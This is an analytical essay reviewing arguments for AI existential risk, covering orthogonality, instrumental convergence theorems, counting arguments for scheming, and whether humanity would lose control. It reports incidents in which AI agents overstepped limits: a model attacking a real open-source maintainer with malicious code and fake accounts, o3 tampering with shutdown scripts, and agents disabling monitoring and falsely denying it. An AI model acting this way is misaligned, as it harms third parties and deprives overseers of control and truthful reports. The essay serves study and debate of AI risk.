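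If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the first one is hard to defend. AlphaGo is superhuman at finding good moves, but it isn't dangerous because it considers nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to recognize that it can't win if someone turns it off. Müller and Cannon see no reason why a system that can consider this wouldn't also question whether winning at Go is worth so much. They compare a foot soldier, who carries out a fixed task, with a general, who keeps working out what the task should be.

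The comparison works less well than they suppose. Their general gives up a battle to win the war, so she takes a much wider view and revises her smaller aims without questioning her final goal. A dangerous planner needs this ability, but it is still an ability to find means to a goal.

The orthogonality thesis also does not rule out any particular thought, because it concerns which goals an agent can have. An improved AlphaGo could agree that killing people is wrong and still care only about Go. Müller and Cannon reply that this possibility needs a defence, because several traditions in ethics hold that anyone who really sees that an act is right thereby has a motive to do it. They are right that this is contested, but the disagreement is now about moral motivation rather than an ambiguous word. They also suggest that someone who separates moral insight from motivation no longer needs the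 orthogonality thesis. This seems mistaken, since the thesis holds that a brilliant system with moral knowledge could have a bad goal.

Readers of the paper added that people have general intelligence and still have wildly different aims. One imagined an American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist who both become far more intelligent without changing sides. Another reader objected that proponents mostly believe a superintelligence could escape human control, not that it definitely would, and one author acknowledged that the argument might then take a different form. Even if reflection did lead a superintelligence to moral truth, people might not be safe. Müller and Cannon themselves see some merit in the view that human extinction would be ethically best.

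Carlsmith's version avoids the charge of ambiguity because all his premises are about APS systems, which he defines once. These systems already reason about the world beyond their assigned task, whatever their goals are. The objection still gives some reason to doubt his probabilities, because if capable systems tend to reflect on their goals and improve them, fewer will end up with bad ones.

This fits a point Carlsmith credited to Chalmers, that what is possible in principle may be rare in practice. A chess grandmaster could in principle want to lose every game, but people become grandmasters by trying to win. Orthogonality refutes the claim that a sufficiently intelligent system must be good, but it gives no reason to think the system will probably be bad. Some proponents try to supply that reason with a counting argument. They infer that because a large share of possible goals are bad,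 the goals we instil will probably be bad too. Others look at how training works and how trained systems behave.

### The attack on a real software project

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity exercise in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026)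 reports that no real-world harm resulted.

The model had called the maintainer a "persona", as if this person were part of the exercise. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested whether that belief explained the attack. On long tasks, a model periodically summarises its work so far and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the exercise. They then either let the model continue, with a simulator standing in for the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer. They ran 25 continuations at each of nine levels of added information, from none to all 16 pieces.

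Once the researchers had made about four additions, Mythos 5 wrote more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. The additions did not make it attack less, and with all 16 in place it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

Five of the six other models in the main comparison, including two from OpenAI, also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between what models said and what they did in just three models, all of them Claude models.

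Järviniemi and colleagues also catalogued 15 kinds of bad argument in the models' answers about the maintainer. In a common one, models treated a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the project was bait, though plenty of human programmers keep such a file. All the bad arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would make the attack acceptable. Mythos 5 used them more than any other model, including less capable Claude models, so a lack of ability does not explain them. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning". They suspect that training favoured models that reach whatever conclusion lets them finish the task, but they lacked the information about training needed to confirm it.

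These results bear on Barnett's proposal to ask a model whether an outcome is bad. Given enough evidence, Mythos 5 usually answered correctly, as he would expect. But when the researchers repeated the question after every step of the attack, it answered more and more often that the maintainer was simulated, which made its answers less reliable when an overseer would have needed them most.

To find out whether the incident was a fluke, the researchers built 100 simulated scenarios in which a model stuck on a cybersecurity exercise could attack an uninvolved third party. They recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code, and the main reason it gave when it didn't.

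| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
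| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

A low rate is less reassuring if the model held back because the attack looked too difficult. GPT-5.5 never attempted a delivery, but a more capable model with the same priorities might have.

### How skeptics can read the incident

A skeptic can point out that AISI had misconfigured the exercise, leaving it with no apparent solution. Cyber Daily reports AISI's view that this pushed the models towards more transgressive methods. The Record quotes AISI's advice to interpret the incident "with caution and nuance", since the institute's design choices had partly enabled it. Cybersecurity exercises also often contain simulated people and services, so the model's suspicion was not absurd at first, though it became hard to defend as evidence against it accumulated.

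Mythos 5 also showed no sign of an alien goal. Järviniemi and colleagues think it was probably trying to complete the task it had been given. An explicit prohibition stopped it in 22 of 25 runs, so it was not indifferent to what people told it. It may not have judged the attack harmful at the time. Depending on the model, between 11 and 57 per cent of the runs with attacks included any explicit reasoning about real-world harm. Failing to consider harm is a different fault from considering it and not caring, and it may be easier to fix.

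This reading is plausible, but the incident still partly resembles the story of Mickey's broom, because the model pursued its assigned objective at the expense of something nobody had thought to mention. AISI said it had not been clear before the incident that models with alignment training needed to be told to leave outsiders alone. Mythos 5 could state the missing condition when asked, so a lack of understanding did not cause the failure. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its alignment training may have carried over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks. If so, this would be goal misgeneralisation in a system that can describe the intended goal.

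The frequency of such failures is also in dispute. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further case as severe. Serious failures look extremely rare by that count, but most of those transcripts probably gave the model no comparable opportunity. AISI's exercise did give Mythos 5 such an opportunity, and the model overstepped in about a fifth of the runs. In a different setting, Souly, Kirk and colleagues' *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* tested whether four earlier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and confirmed no instances.

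The best evidence for optimism is that Claude models released after Mythos 5 hardly ever attacked in the simulated scenarios. Developers may have found a way to correct the fault within months, much as Garfinkel would predict. But the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment test, while Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 per cent of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell how much of the improvement came from better goals and how much from better recognition of tests.

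## Would AI systems with bad goals seek power?

A bad goal does not by itself threaten humanity's control over its future, as Carlsmith's example of the electrical grid showed. The case for AI risk therefore also depends on the claim that systems with bad goals will try to gain power over people. Proponents usually support this claim with instrumental convergence, the idea that survival and resources help with almost any goal. By 2019 that idea was more than ten years old, and some of the best-known AI researchers still thought it was wrong.

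### A robot that fetches coffee

In September 2019 Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador published "Don't Fear the Terminator" in *Scientific American*. They argued that people overestimate the risk of an accidental AI takeover by confusing intelligence with a drive to dominate. Evolution gave humans that drive, they said, but machines did not evolve. LeCun shared the article on Facebook, and *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* records the argument that followed in the comments.

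Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, answered with a toy problem. A robot gets a reward of 1 for fetching coffee and no reward for anything else. There is a chance *p* that a person nearby will switch it off first, but the robot has a button that disables the person. If the robot leaves the person alone, its expected reward is 1 − *p*. If it presses the button, its expected reward is 1. So for any *p* above zero, the best policy is to press the button, because the robot can't fetch the coffee if it's switched off. This is true even though nobody gave the robot a wish to survive or to dominate.

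LeCun replied that only a very stupid designer would leave the objective so bare. In the example, a penalty *c* for harming the person lowers the value of pressing to 1 − *c*, so the robot leaves the person alone whenever *c* is larger than *p*. He added that the robot loses its reason to survive once it has delivered the coffee, that people can revise an objective when something goes wrong, and that they could build specialised machines to stop a rogue one. Zador doubted that violence would often be the best policy, because people retaliate. He argued that a robot too powerful to be deterred by retaliation could just put a force field around its off switch. This did not reassure Russell, because a robot that nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes he wants to prevent.

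They also disagreed about whether designers are that careless. LeCun said Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell said this proved his point, because the company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. LeCun thought it proved the opposite, because the company had noticed and changed it. Yoshua Bengio, who moderated, concluded that everything depended on whether people could solve the alignment problem. He suggested that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of success, but Russell would not.

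Russell's mathematics was correct, and LeCun was right that it describes a robot with a badly designed objective, but neither seems to have persuaded the other. Alexander Turner was a doctoral student already trying to prove a theorem about instrumental convergence. He later wrote in *Review of debate on instrumental convergence* that the participants should have been debating how probable it is that seeking power is the best policy, given what people believe about the objectives an agent might have, because one example shows only that some objectives reward power-seeking.

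### Two rooms and an off switch

Turner answered in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, later revised), written with Smith and three other co-authors. The paper cites LeCun and Zador among those who suspect that worries about power-seeking come from treating machines as if they were human. LeCun and Zador's article did not start Turner's research, but it gave the paper a specific view to argue against.

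The theorem is about a simplified world with a finite number of states. At each step the agent takes an action, moves to a state and collects that state's reward. A reward function gives the reward for each state and represents the agent's goal. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible, after discounting later rewards. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by a factor γ (gamma), which is less than 1. A patient agent has a γ close to 1.

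In one of the paper's small examples, an agent chooses between shutdown, a left-hand room and a right-hand room, and cannot reverse the choice. Each room has two corners. The table gives the power of each place for a very patient agent if every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1.

| Where the agent goes | What it can do there | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Stay in one state for ever | 0.50 |
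| Left-hand room | Stay in the first corner, or go back and forth between the two | 0.58 |
| Right-hand room | Stay in either corner, or go back and forth | 0.67 |

By the power of a state, Turner and colleagues mean how well an agent that starts there could do on average over many possible goals:

Power(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over reward functions *R*, of [*V*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*(*s*) is the total reward that an optimal agent collects from state *s* onwards, and *R*(*s*) is the reward for *s*. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent can't change where it already is. The factor in front turns the total into an average per step. After shutdown the agent collects the same random reward at every step, which averages 1/2. In the right-hand room it settles in whichever corner has the higher reward, and the larger of two random numbers averages 2/3. In the left-hand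 room it can spend only half its time in the second corner, even if that corner has the higher reward.

These figures depend on the assumption that rewards are random. If shutdown were the only state with a reward, it would also be the state with the most power. Turner and colleagues avoid relying on this assumption by comparing every reward function with its relabellings, which assign the same rewards to different states. Thorstad illustrates this with an agent that values shutdown at 3, each left corner at 2 and each right corner at 1. This agent prefers to shut down, but it would prefer to go right if the rewards for shutdown and one right corner were swapped.

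The proof pairs each relabelling that favours left with one that favours right. An agent in the right-hand room can do everything it could do in the left-hand room, under different names, and can also stay in the second corner. So whenever a reward function makes left the better choice, swapping the rewards of the two rooms makes right the better choice. Turner and colleagues compare this to an election in which every vote for left is matched by a vote for right, so left can never win. When they write that "most" reward functions favour going right, they mean that for any reward function, at least as many of its relabellings favour right as favour left. They do not mean that most of the goals people would actually give an AI system favour going right.

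Suppose the agent cares only about its long-run average reward. It can then settle permanently in one of four places: shutdown, one corner on the left, or two on the right. Each has the highest reward of the four in a quarter of the relabellings, so avoiding shutdown is optimal in at least three-quarters of them. The 2019 theorem guaranteed only half. Turner and Tadepalli proved the stronger result in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They also suggested that in Pac-Man, where a living player can still reach thousands of other endings, perhaps one reward function in a million would make dying immediately the best choice.

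Turner and colleagues also conjectured, but did not prove, the more frightening claim that optimal agents who care about the distant future would tend to accumulate resources at everyone else's expense.

### Turner's second thoughts

The 2019 paper contains several warnings against reading too much into it. Counting relabellings treats them all as equally likely, but designers try to choose good rewards. Trained systems are rarely optimal. The paper also leaves open whether or when agents that seek power in this sense would take power away from others. Power here means having options, which can be harmless. By the same theorem, a robot crossing a room will tend not to smash a vase, because an intact vase leaves more options than a broken one.

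In an online exchange with Turner, Richard Ngo argued that an optimal policy for anything like the real world would resemble a cheat sheet with the perfect answer to every situation, and that studying one teaches people little about systems that have to learn. Turner disagreed at the time, but later added a note that Ngo had been right and that ignoring him had made the work much less useful.

The 2022 paper no longer requires agents to be optimal, whether or not Ngo prompted the change. It covers any decision-making method that people can "retarget", meaning they can point it at different outcomes by changing a setting such as the reward function. An agent that picks the best of a few random plans would count. If far more outcomes are open to an agent that stays switched on, most settings will lead it to stay switched on.

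Turner's other reservation is that both papers treat the reward function as the agent's goal. He now thinks that reward in modern training mostly controls how strongly each example changes the network, so a system trained with rewards need not want them. The agent that collected useless keys in the maze is a simple example. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, a 2024 essay, he called both papers irrelevant counting arguments and regretted the thousands of hours he had spent on them. He still worried that people would deliberately build AI agents and set them to work on very large projects, a concern that does not depend on the theorems.

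### Useful, wanted, and wanted at any cost

Bostrom had put instrumental convergence into one sentence, which begins with what would help an agent and ends with what agents are likely to do. Thorstad thinks that this runs two claims together, and that the case for AI risk needs a third and much stronger one:

1. Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of agents will pursue power.
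3. A wide range of agents will pursue it so far that, if they succeed, humanity permanently and catastrophically loses control.

His example is money, which would help him with many of his goals. He does pursue it, since he expects a salary every month, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries. A state can want power and still not wipe out its rivals, perhaps because it gives some weight to the welfare of people abroad.

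Showing that an AI system is misaligned does not show that it would seek catastrophic amounts of power, because misalignment comes in degrees. A system that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned. Thorstad argues that to seek that much power, a system would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or care so much about something else that disempowerment hardly counted. He doubts that training will go that badly wrong in systems that understand morality as well as language models do. He gave GPT-4o a scenario of Russell's, in which a superintelligence's sole aim is to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether, in that position, it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

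The refusal is good evidence that models can recognise a catastrophe, but weaker evidence about what they will do, since Claude Mythos 5 often stated that an attack would harm a real person and then carried on with it.

Thorstad makes three objections to Turner's theorem. One is that the theorem supports the wrong premise. If an AI system were already trying to disempower humanity, its resistance to shutdown would help explain why people can't stop it, but not why it was trying in the first place. The resource conjecture would help explain why it was trying, but nobody has derived that conjecture from the theorem.

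He also thinks that the threat, as the theorem describes it, would be easy to remove. Engineers could replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a huge network of states in which the agent can move freely but which it can never leave. Each state is a harmless internal activity, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room, so by Turner's own reasoning most reward functions favour going there. If a defender of the theorem accepts this, then engineers can make AI safe by offering it Dreamland. The more natural reply is that a clever agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same and treat them as one. But then we can't conclude much about shutdown from the number of states in a model either, because that number depends on how finely the modeller has divided the world.

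Thorstad's last objection is about motivation. He would much rather help an old woman across the road than rob her, but he would rob her if those two values were swapped. If we add blackmail and murder to the options, most ways of reassigning his values among them would make him a criminal. It doesn't follow that he is lucky not to be one, because his genes and upbringing made those other values very unlikely, and the number of crimes he could commit doesn't change how unlikely they were. He expects harmful values to be similarly unlikely in an AI system with a moderate capacity for moral learning and reasonable training data.

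*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) also covers an earlier version of the argument, a 2015 theorem by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares. They divided the universe into regions and let an agent move resources between them. An agent that is indifferent to what happens in a region will prefer to strip it if its resources are more useful elsewhere. This is hard to dispute, but the danger to humans comes from the assumption that the agent doesn't care about the region they live in. Thorstad objects more generally that the theorems describe a "wise fool", clever enough to defeat humanity but simple enough for a basic model of reinforcement learning to describe.

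His objections succeed against the theorems but do less damage to Carlsmith's argument, which does not rest on any theorem. Carlsmith also needs less than Thorstad's third claim, because his Power-Seeking premise requires only that *some* deployed systems seek power on a large scale. A small share could be enough if companies deploy millions of them. The comparison with the old woman assumes that training gives an AI system something like the values that genes and upbringing gave Thorstad. Proponents doubt that, so the disagreement is again about Alignment Difficulty.

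### What follows if the goals are random

Other philosophers have asked how much instrumental convergence would show if its proponents' assumptions were correct. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, a 2023 draft later published as *Instrumental Divergence*, J. Dmitri Gallow grants that a superintelligent system will have desires and that, without careful planning, people should treat these as a random draw from all possible desires. He finds that even random desires would bias a rational agent towards leaving less to chance, keeping its present desires, and choosing actions that give it more choices later.

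Of the biases Gallow finds, only the one towards keeping one's desires comes directly from Bostrom's list, and Gallow does not find a general bias towards seeking power. A preference for more choices need not be a preference for power. Gallow points out that disempowering humanity could remove options, because the agent would have fewer others to deal with.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, thinks there is more truth in the old idea than this. He describes a situation by the lotteries it offers, each a set of possible outcomes with their probabilities. One situation gives an agent more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. An agent in the more powerful situation can never do worse, and for some goals it does better, so an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose that situation. If the extra lotteries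 extend the agent's options in every direction, as more money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose the more powerful situation and will even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to reach it.

Survival fits this pattern. An AI system that stays switched on can still do nothing, as it would if shut down, but it also has other options. Information fits too, because an agent can always ignore what it learns. I. J. Good, known for the idea of an intelligence explosion, published a similar result in 1966, showing that free information never lowers an agent's expected utility.

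Gallow had warned that some definitions make it trivially true that power is useful, such as defining "power" as being able to get what you want at no cost. Tarsney's definition avoids this because it doesn't mention what the agent wants. It also avoids the trick behind Dreamland because it compares actual outcomes rather than relabelled ones, and neither room offers counting sheep as an outcome. But the definition is so strict that it rarely applies, since nearly every real choice closes some options while opening others. Even staying switched on and doing nothing might alarm people into actions they would not have taken otherwise. Tarsney proves that no measure of power that most random agents would follow can rank every pair of options, so any such measure makes no prediction for the pairs it leaves unranked.

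The main exception is an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Such an agent could bring about almost any outcome, so whatever it wanted, its position would be better than almost any other. This is uncomfortable for both sides, because instrumental convergence gives little guidance about the systems people can test and much more about systems that could take over, which nobody can safely test.

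Bales and colleagues had already questioned the assumption of random goals, criticising both Gallow's negative results and the proponents' positive ones for relying on it. The goals of future systems will depend on what designers intend, what data they use and how training works, so a result about typical goals may not apply to any real system. The criticism is right, and it makes the question less philosophical, since only research on training can answer it.

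Philosophers still disagree about what rationality requires. Omohundro's chess robot would protect its utility function, and Gallow agreed that agents have some reason to do this. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) argues instead that an agent can be fully rational about means and ends without preserving its goals. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Nathaniel Sharadin observes that the argument depends on what it means for an action to "promote" a goal, and argues that neither of the main accounts of promotion makes instrumental convergence dangerous.

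### Aeroplane windows and schemers

Turner's theorem is one of several counting arguments, in which people infer that the systems they build will probably have some property because most possible systems have it. Garfinkel attacked this reasoning in his interview with Lempel and colleagues. If an aeroplane has ten windows that can each be open or shut, at least one is open in 1,023 of the 1,024 possible arrangements. Yet nobody expects airliners to fly with their windows open, because engineers choose designs that people can survive in. Garfinkel allowed that the proportion of possible designs with a property might be some evidence, but he thought that how people choose between designs usually matters more.

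Carlsmith used a counting argument in a 2023 report on scheming, which is when an AI system behaves well in training in order to gain power later. It runs roughly as follows:

1. To score well in training without scheming, a model needs fairly specific goals.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because scoring well now will help it pursue that goal later.
3. So there are more possible schemers that score well than non-schemers that do.
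4. So, other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

Carlsmith himself relied on a vaguer version of the argument. He argued that there seem to be many ways for training to produce a schemer, so people should take the possibility seriously unless they have a reason to think training will avoid it. He put the probability of getting a schemer at about 25 per cent for goal-directed models that are sophisticated enough to scheme and are trained by ordinary methods.

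Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in 2024 that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't learn anything. One of their examples is a network that learns to add two numbers below 10,000. There are 100 million possible sums, and the researchers trained the network on 992 of them. A network could get those 992 right and answer the rest in any way, and nearly all of those ways get nearly all the remaining sums wrong. Counting those ways would lead us to expect the network to fail on sums it has not seen, but such networks do learn to add.

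The main reply is that Belrose and Pope counted the wrong things. A reader of Turner's essay pointed out that the researchers best known for counting arguments, such as Evan Hubinger, do not endorse counting functions, meaning complete lists of answers. Hubinger said he meant counting the settings of a network's internal parameters, or the programs that could produce its behaviour. Many different settings can produce the same function, so training may still easily find a function that is one among trillions. Turner answered that nobody, including Hubinger, understands the possible settings well enough to estimate what share of them produce schemers.

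The addition example refutes the step from "most" to "probably". But it shows only that training can favour a rare and useful result, and a schemer that scores well is also useful, at least until it stops cooperating. Turner, who agreed with Belrose and Pope, accepted that they had removed a common argument for scheming without proving that scheming won't happen. The example doesn't refute Carlsmith's vaguer version, because he asks only for a reason why training would avoid schemers. But his version doesn't support a high probability of scheming, which would need evidence from real systems.

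### What AI agents have done so far

Rose Hadshar's 2023 paper *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* found many systems that exploited flaws in their objectives, but no public example of a real AI system that sought power in a misaligned way. Hadshar considered the conceptual arguments for power-seeking strong, and judged the evidence as a whole to be concerning but inconclusive.

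Later tests closely resembled Russell's toy problem. *Shutdown resistance in large language models* (2025) describes tests in which Palisade Research gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 often tampered with the shutdown script and carried on working. When it was instructed to allow the shutdown, the kind of simple safeguard LeCun had in mind, it tampered much less often but still did so sometimes.

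In October 2026, OpenAI described two recent cases outside such tests. Its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*), and one of them then falsely denied having done so. OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign", with the agents just being too persistent, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

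On the benign reading, the agents wanted only to finish their work, and the monitoring was in the way. This would not refute Russell's point that even a task as ordinary as getting coffee can give a robot reason enough to get rid of human control. But LeCun's reply would also hold, because such an agent has no use for its freedom once the task is over. The false denial fits the benign reading less well. It could be a mistake about what the agent had done or an attempt to avoid correction, and two cases are too few to tell.

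These cases and the Hugging Face break-in make it hard to deny that some AI agents take power nobody offered them when it helps with a task. They support Thorstad's second claim, at least for small amounts of power. They give much less support to his third, because none of these agents is known to have sought more power than its task called for.

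## Would humanity as a whole lose control?

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face or weakened OpenAI's monitoring gained a little power for a short time. Carlsmith's last two premises are that nearly everyone will lose power for good (Disempowerment, 40 per cent) and that this loss would be an existential catastrophe (Catastrophe, 95 per cent).

### One dominant system or many

Bostrom worried most about a single AI system with a decisive strategic advantage, an outcome that a close rival could prevent. Carlsmith's argument also covers many competing systems that together leave people without a say. He said the human position would be "tenuous" if basically all of the most capable systems were seeking power in unintended ways and those systems were driving most scientific, technological and economic growth.

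The first condition is harder to meet than the Power-Seeking premise, which needs only some systems to be misaligned. If the other systems are aligned, they can help stop the misaligned ones. The first condition is most likely to hold if the faults share a cause. For example, if every developer uses similar training methods, a flaw in those methods could affect nearly all the best systems at once.

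In a commentary on a paper by Cappelen and colleagues, the philosopher Leonard Dung suggested that aligned AI systems might restrain misaligned ones. Cappelen and colleagues replied with a simple model. Let *p* be the chance that a superintelligent system turns out to be aligned. If there is only one such system, humanity survives with probability *p*. If there are many, the fraction that are aligned is about *p*. If these systems bargain instead of fighting, the aligned ones get about that fraction of the world's resources, and humanity is certain to survive. If *p* is one half, for example, a single system gives people an even chance of getting everything, while many systems guarantee them about half. Cautious people would prefer the guaranteed half.

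Cappelen and colleagues give three reasons to distrust this model. The systems may fight, the misaligned ones may be able to destroy humanity easily even while aligned ones exist, and making a system safe may make it less capable, which would weaken humanity's allies in any bargain. The model also treats each system's alignment as independent of the others', so it fails if a shared flaw makes them all go wrong. Cappelen and colleagues find it hard to say whether one system or many would be safer, so competition between AI systems gives little reason for confidence.

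### What AI systems would be up against

A very intelligent system could seek power and fail to get it, because success depends on the opposition as well as on the system's own ability. Carlsmith took seriously the resistance that people and institutions would put up. By the time such systems exist, governments and companies should be better at detecting and stopping them, partly because they will have their own AI. A system that could break into the computers of 2021 might do badly against the defences of its own time.

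People also have advantages besides intelligence. They own the factories and guard the weapons, and they built the world's infrastructure for their own use. A misaligned system would need computer chips, and a factory that makes advanced chips costs billions of dollars. It would also need laboratories and experiments to develop new technology, and these take time and are hard to hide.

Carlsmith described ways in which a system might get round these obstacles. It could hire people, including some willing to break the law, and deceive or blackmail others. The more factories, vehicles and weapons people automate, the less human help it would need. It might gain much of its power peacefully, by selling useful goods and services. In an open conflict, it could keep backup copies of itself, and biological weapons would not harm it. Cappelen and colleagues add that deterrence works between countries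 because each can badly hurt the other, which may not be true between people and a much more powerful AI system. The human advantages may therefore not last, but none of this shows that any system could overcome them, and Carlsmith did not think success was a foregone conclusion.

He also thought people might organise an effective response. He thinks that in 1950 he would have predicted more nuclear-armed countries than there are now, and people have avoided human cloning mainly for ethical reasons. But he thought this response could fail in several ways. AI might improve too quickly for people to learn from its failures. Safe systems might cost more or do less than unsafe ones, so that careful developers fall behind. Some systems might behave well for years after deployment, until other systems had disrupted society enough to make seizing power worth the risk.

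People might then have to settle for sharing power. For instance, a system might have made so many copies of itself that removing them all would mean shutting down the internet. Carlsmith doubted that this arrangement would be stable, because a system with long-term goals would still have reasons to seek more power.

### AI as normal technology

The strongest recent case that people will stay in control is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades. They present this as the median outcome and give no probabilities.

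Narayanan and Kapoor divide the feared path to catastrophe into two steps. More capable AI systems first gain more power, and people then lose control of them. Those who fear superintelligence tend to doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they rely on alignment to make powerful systems harmless. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that capabilities will probably keep growing indefinitely, but they think people can limit how much power AI systems get.

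One of Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons is that intelligence is not the same as power. Modern people differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, but better knowledge and tools let them change the planet's climate. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another tool, so they compare it with people who use AI instead of with unaided people. They concede that in chess a human partner can hardly improve on the machine, but they expect few real-world tasks to be like chess.

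They made this claim testable by predicting that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. They regard elections and similar events as partly random, and think trained people already come close to the limit of what anyone can foresee. An AI system that clearly and consistently beat teams of trained forecasters would refute the first prediction.

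Their other main reason is that AI will spread slowly. They argue that inventing better AI methods does little to speed up turning those methods into products or getting people to use the products. Electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but that use took up only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours.

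AI spreads even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help detect the disease early.

Slow adoption gives people time to develop controls. Narayanan and Kapoor favor methods that engineers already use elsewhere, such as audits, monitoring, automatic shut-offs and "least privilege", which means giving a program access only to what its task requires. They don't want a person to approve every action, because approval would either become a formality or make the company lose to a less careful competitor. They expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI, and they expect companies to want that control because unreliable AI is bad for business. In self-driving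 cars, Waymo had a strong safety culture and did well, while Uber had a lax one and had to sell its self-driving unit.

On this view, the treacherous turn is an engineering problem. A robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible might try to steal them, but its owners would shut it down long before they trusted it with anything important. A deceptive system might pass early tests like this, but its developers can examine its internal workings and use other AI to catch it. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the risk may be zero and that research could determine whether it is.

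The essay leaves two important gaps. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI, although weapons are one of the most direct forms of power and a country at war may not wait for safety tests. They also concede that market forces probably failed in social media, where it is hard to trace a harm to a particular product. A slow loss of human control might be hard to trace in the same way, unlike a car crash.

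OpenAI's incidents in 2026 are a further reason to doubt isolation and monitoring, since both failed. If a leading AI company cannot reliably apply these methods, other companies may do worse. But people discovered the failures, and no agent is known to have kept lasting power, so the incidents do not refute the broader view that humanity as a whole would keep control.

### Replies and updates

One 2026 reply, *AI is not normal technology*, objects that gradual effects do not make a technology normal, because something unprecedented can also begin gradually. It grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the labour market of 2035, but considers the more important question to be whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has.

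This objection is good, and it is stronger because Carlsmith's premises run to 2070. If AI takes 40 years to spread, as electricity did, it could still transform the world before then. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world with far more advanced AI than today's, and say they do not know what comes after it. Slow diffusion is therefore mainly a reason to expect more time to prepare.

The pseudonymous blogger theahura argues in *AI is not a normal technology* (2026) that the whole dispute depends on whether AI can learn to do everything people can do. If it can, it can also manage other AI, and people will not be needed as supervisors. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a system able to do a job still needs permission to do it, and that laws can reserve some jobs for people. But then people would keep control only by choice, and they would have to keep paying human supervisors even when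 AI supervisors were cheaper.

Narayanan and Kapoor have also refined their position. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan says the framework is correct unless and until there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. In 2025, he and Kapoor had considered such a discontinuity less likely than a gradual increase in automated AI research, and had argued that the effects would be slow however fast AI methods improved. Narayanan has conceded only part of the point, since he still thinks no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. But whether AI can rapidly improve itself is now a crux for him, as it is for people who expect an intelligence explosion.

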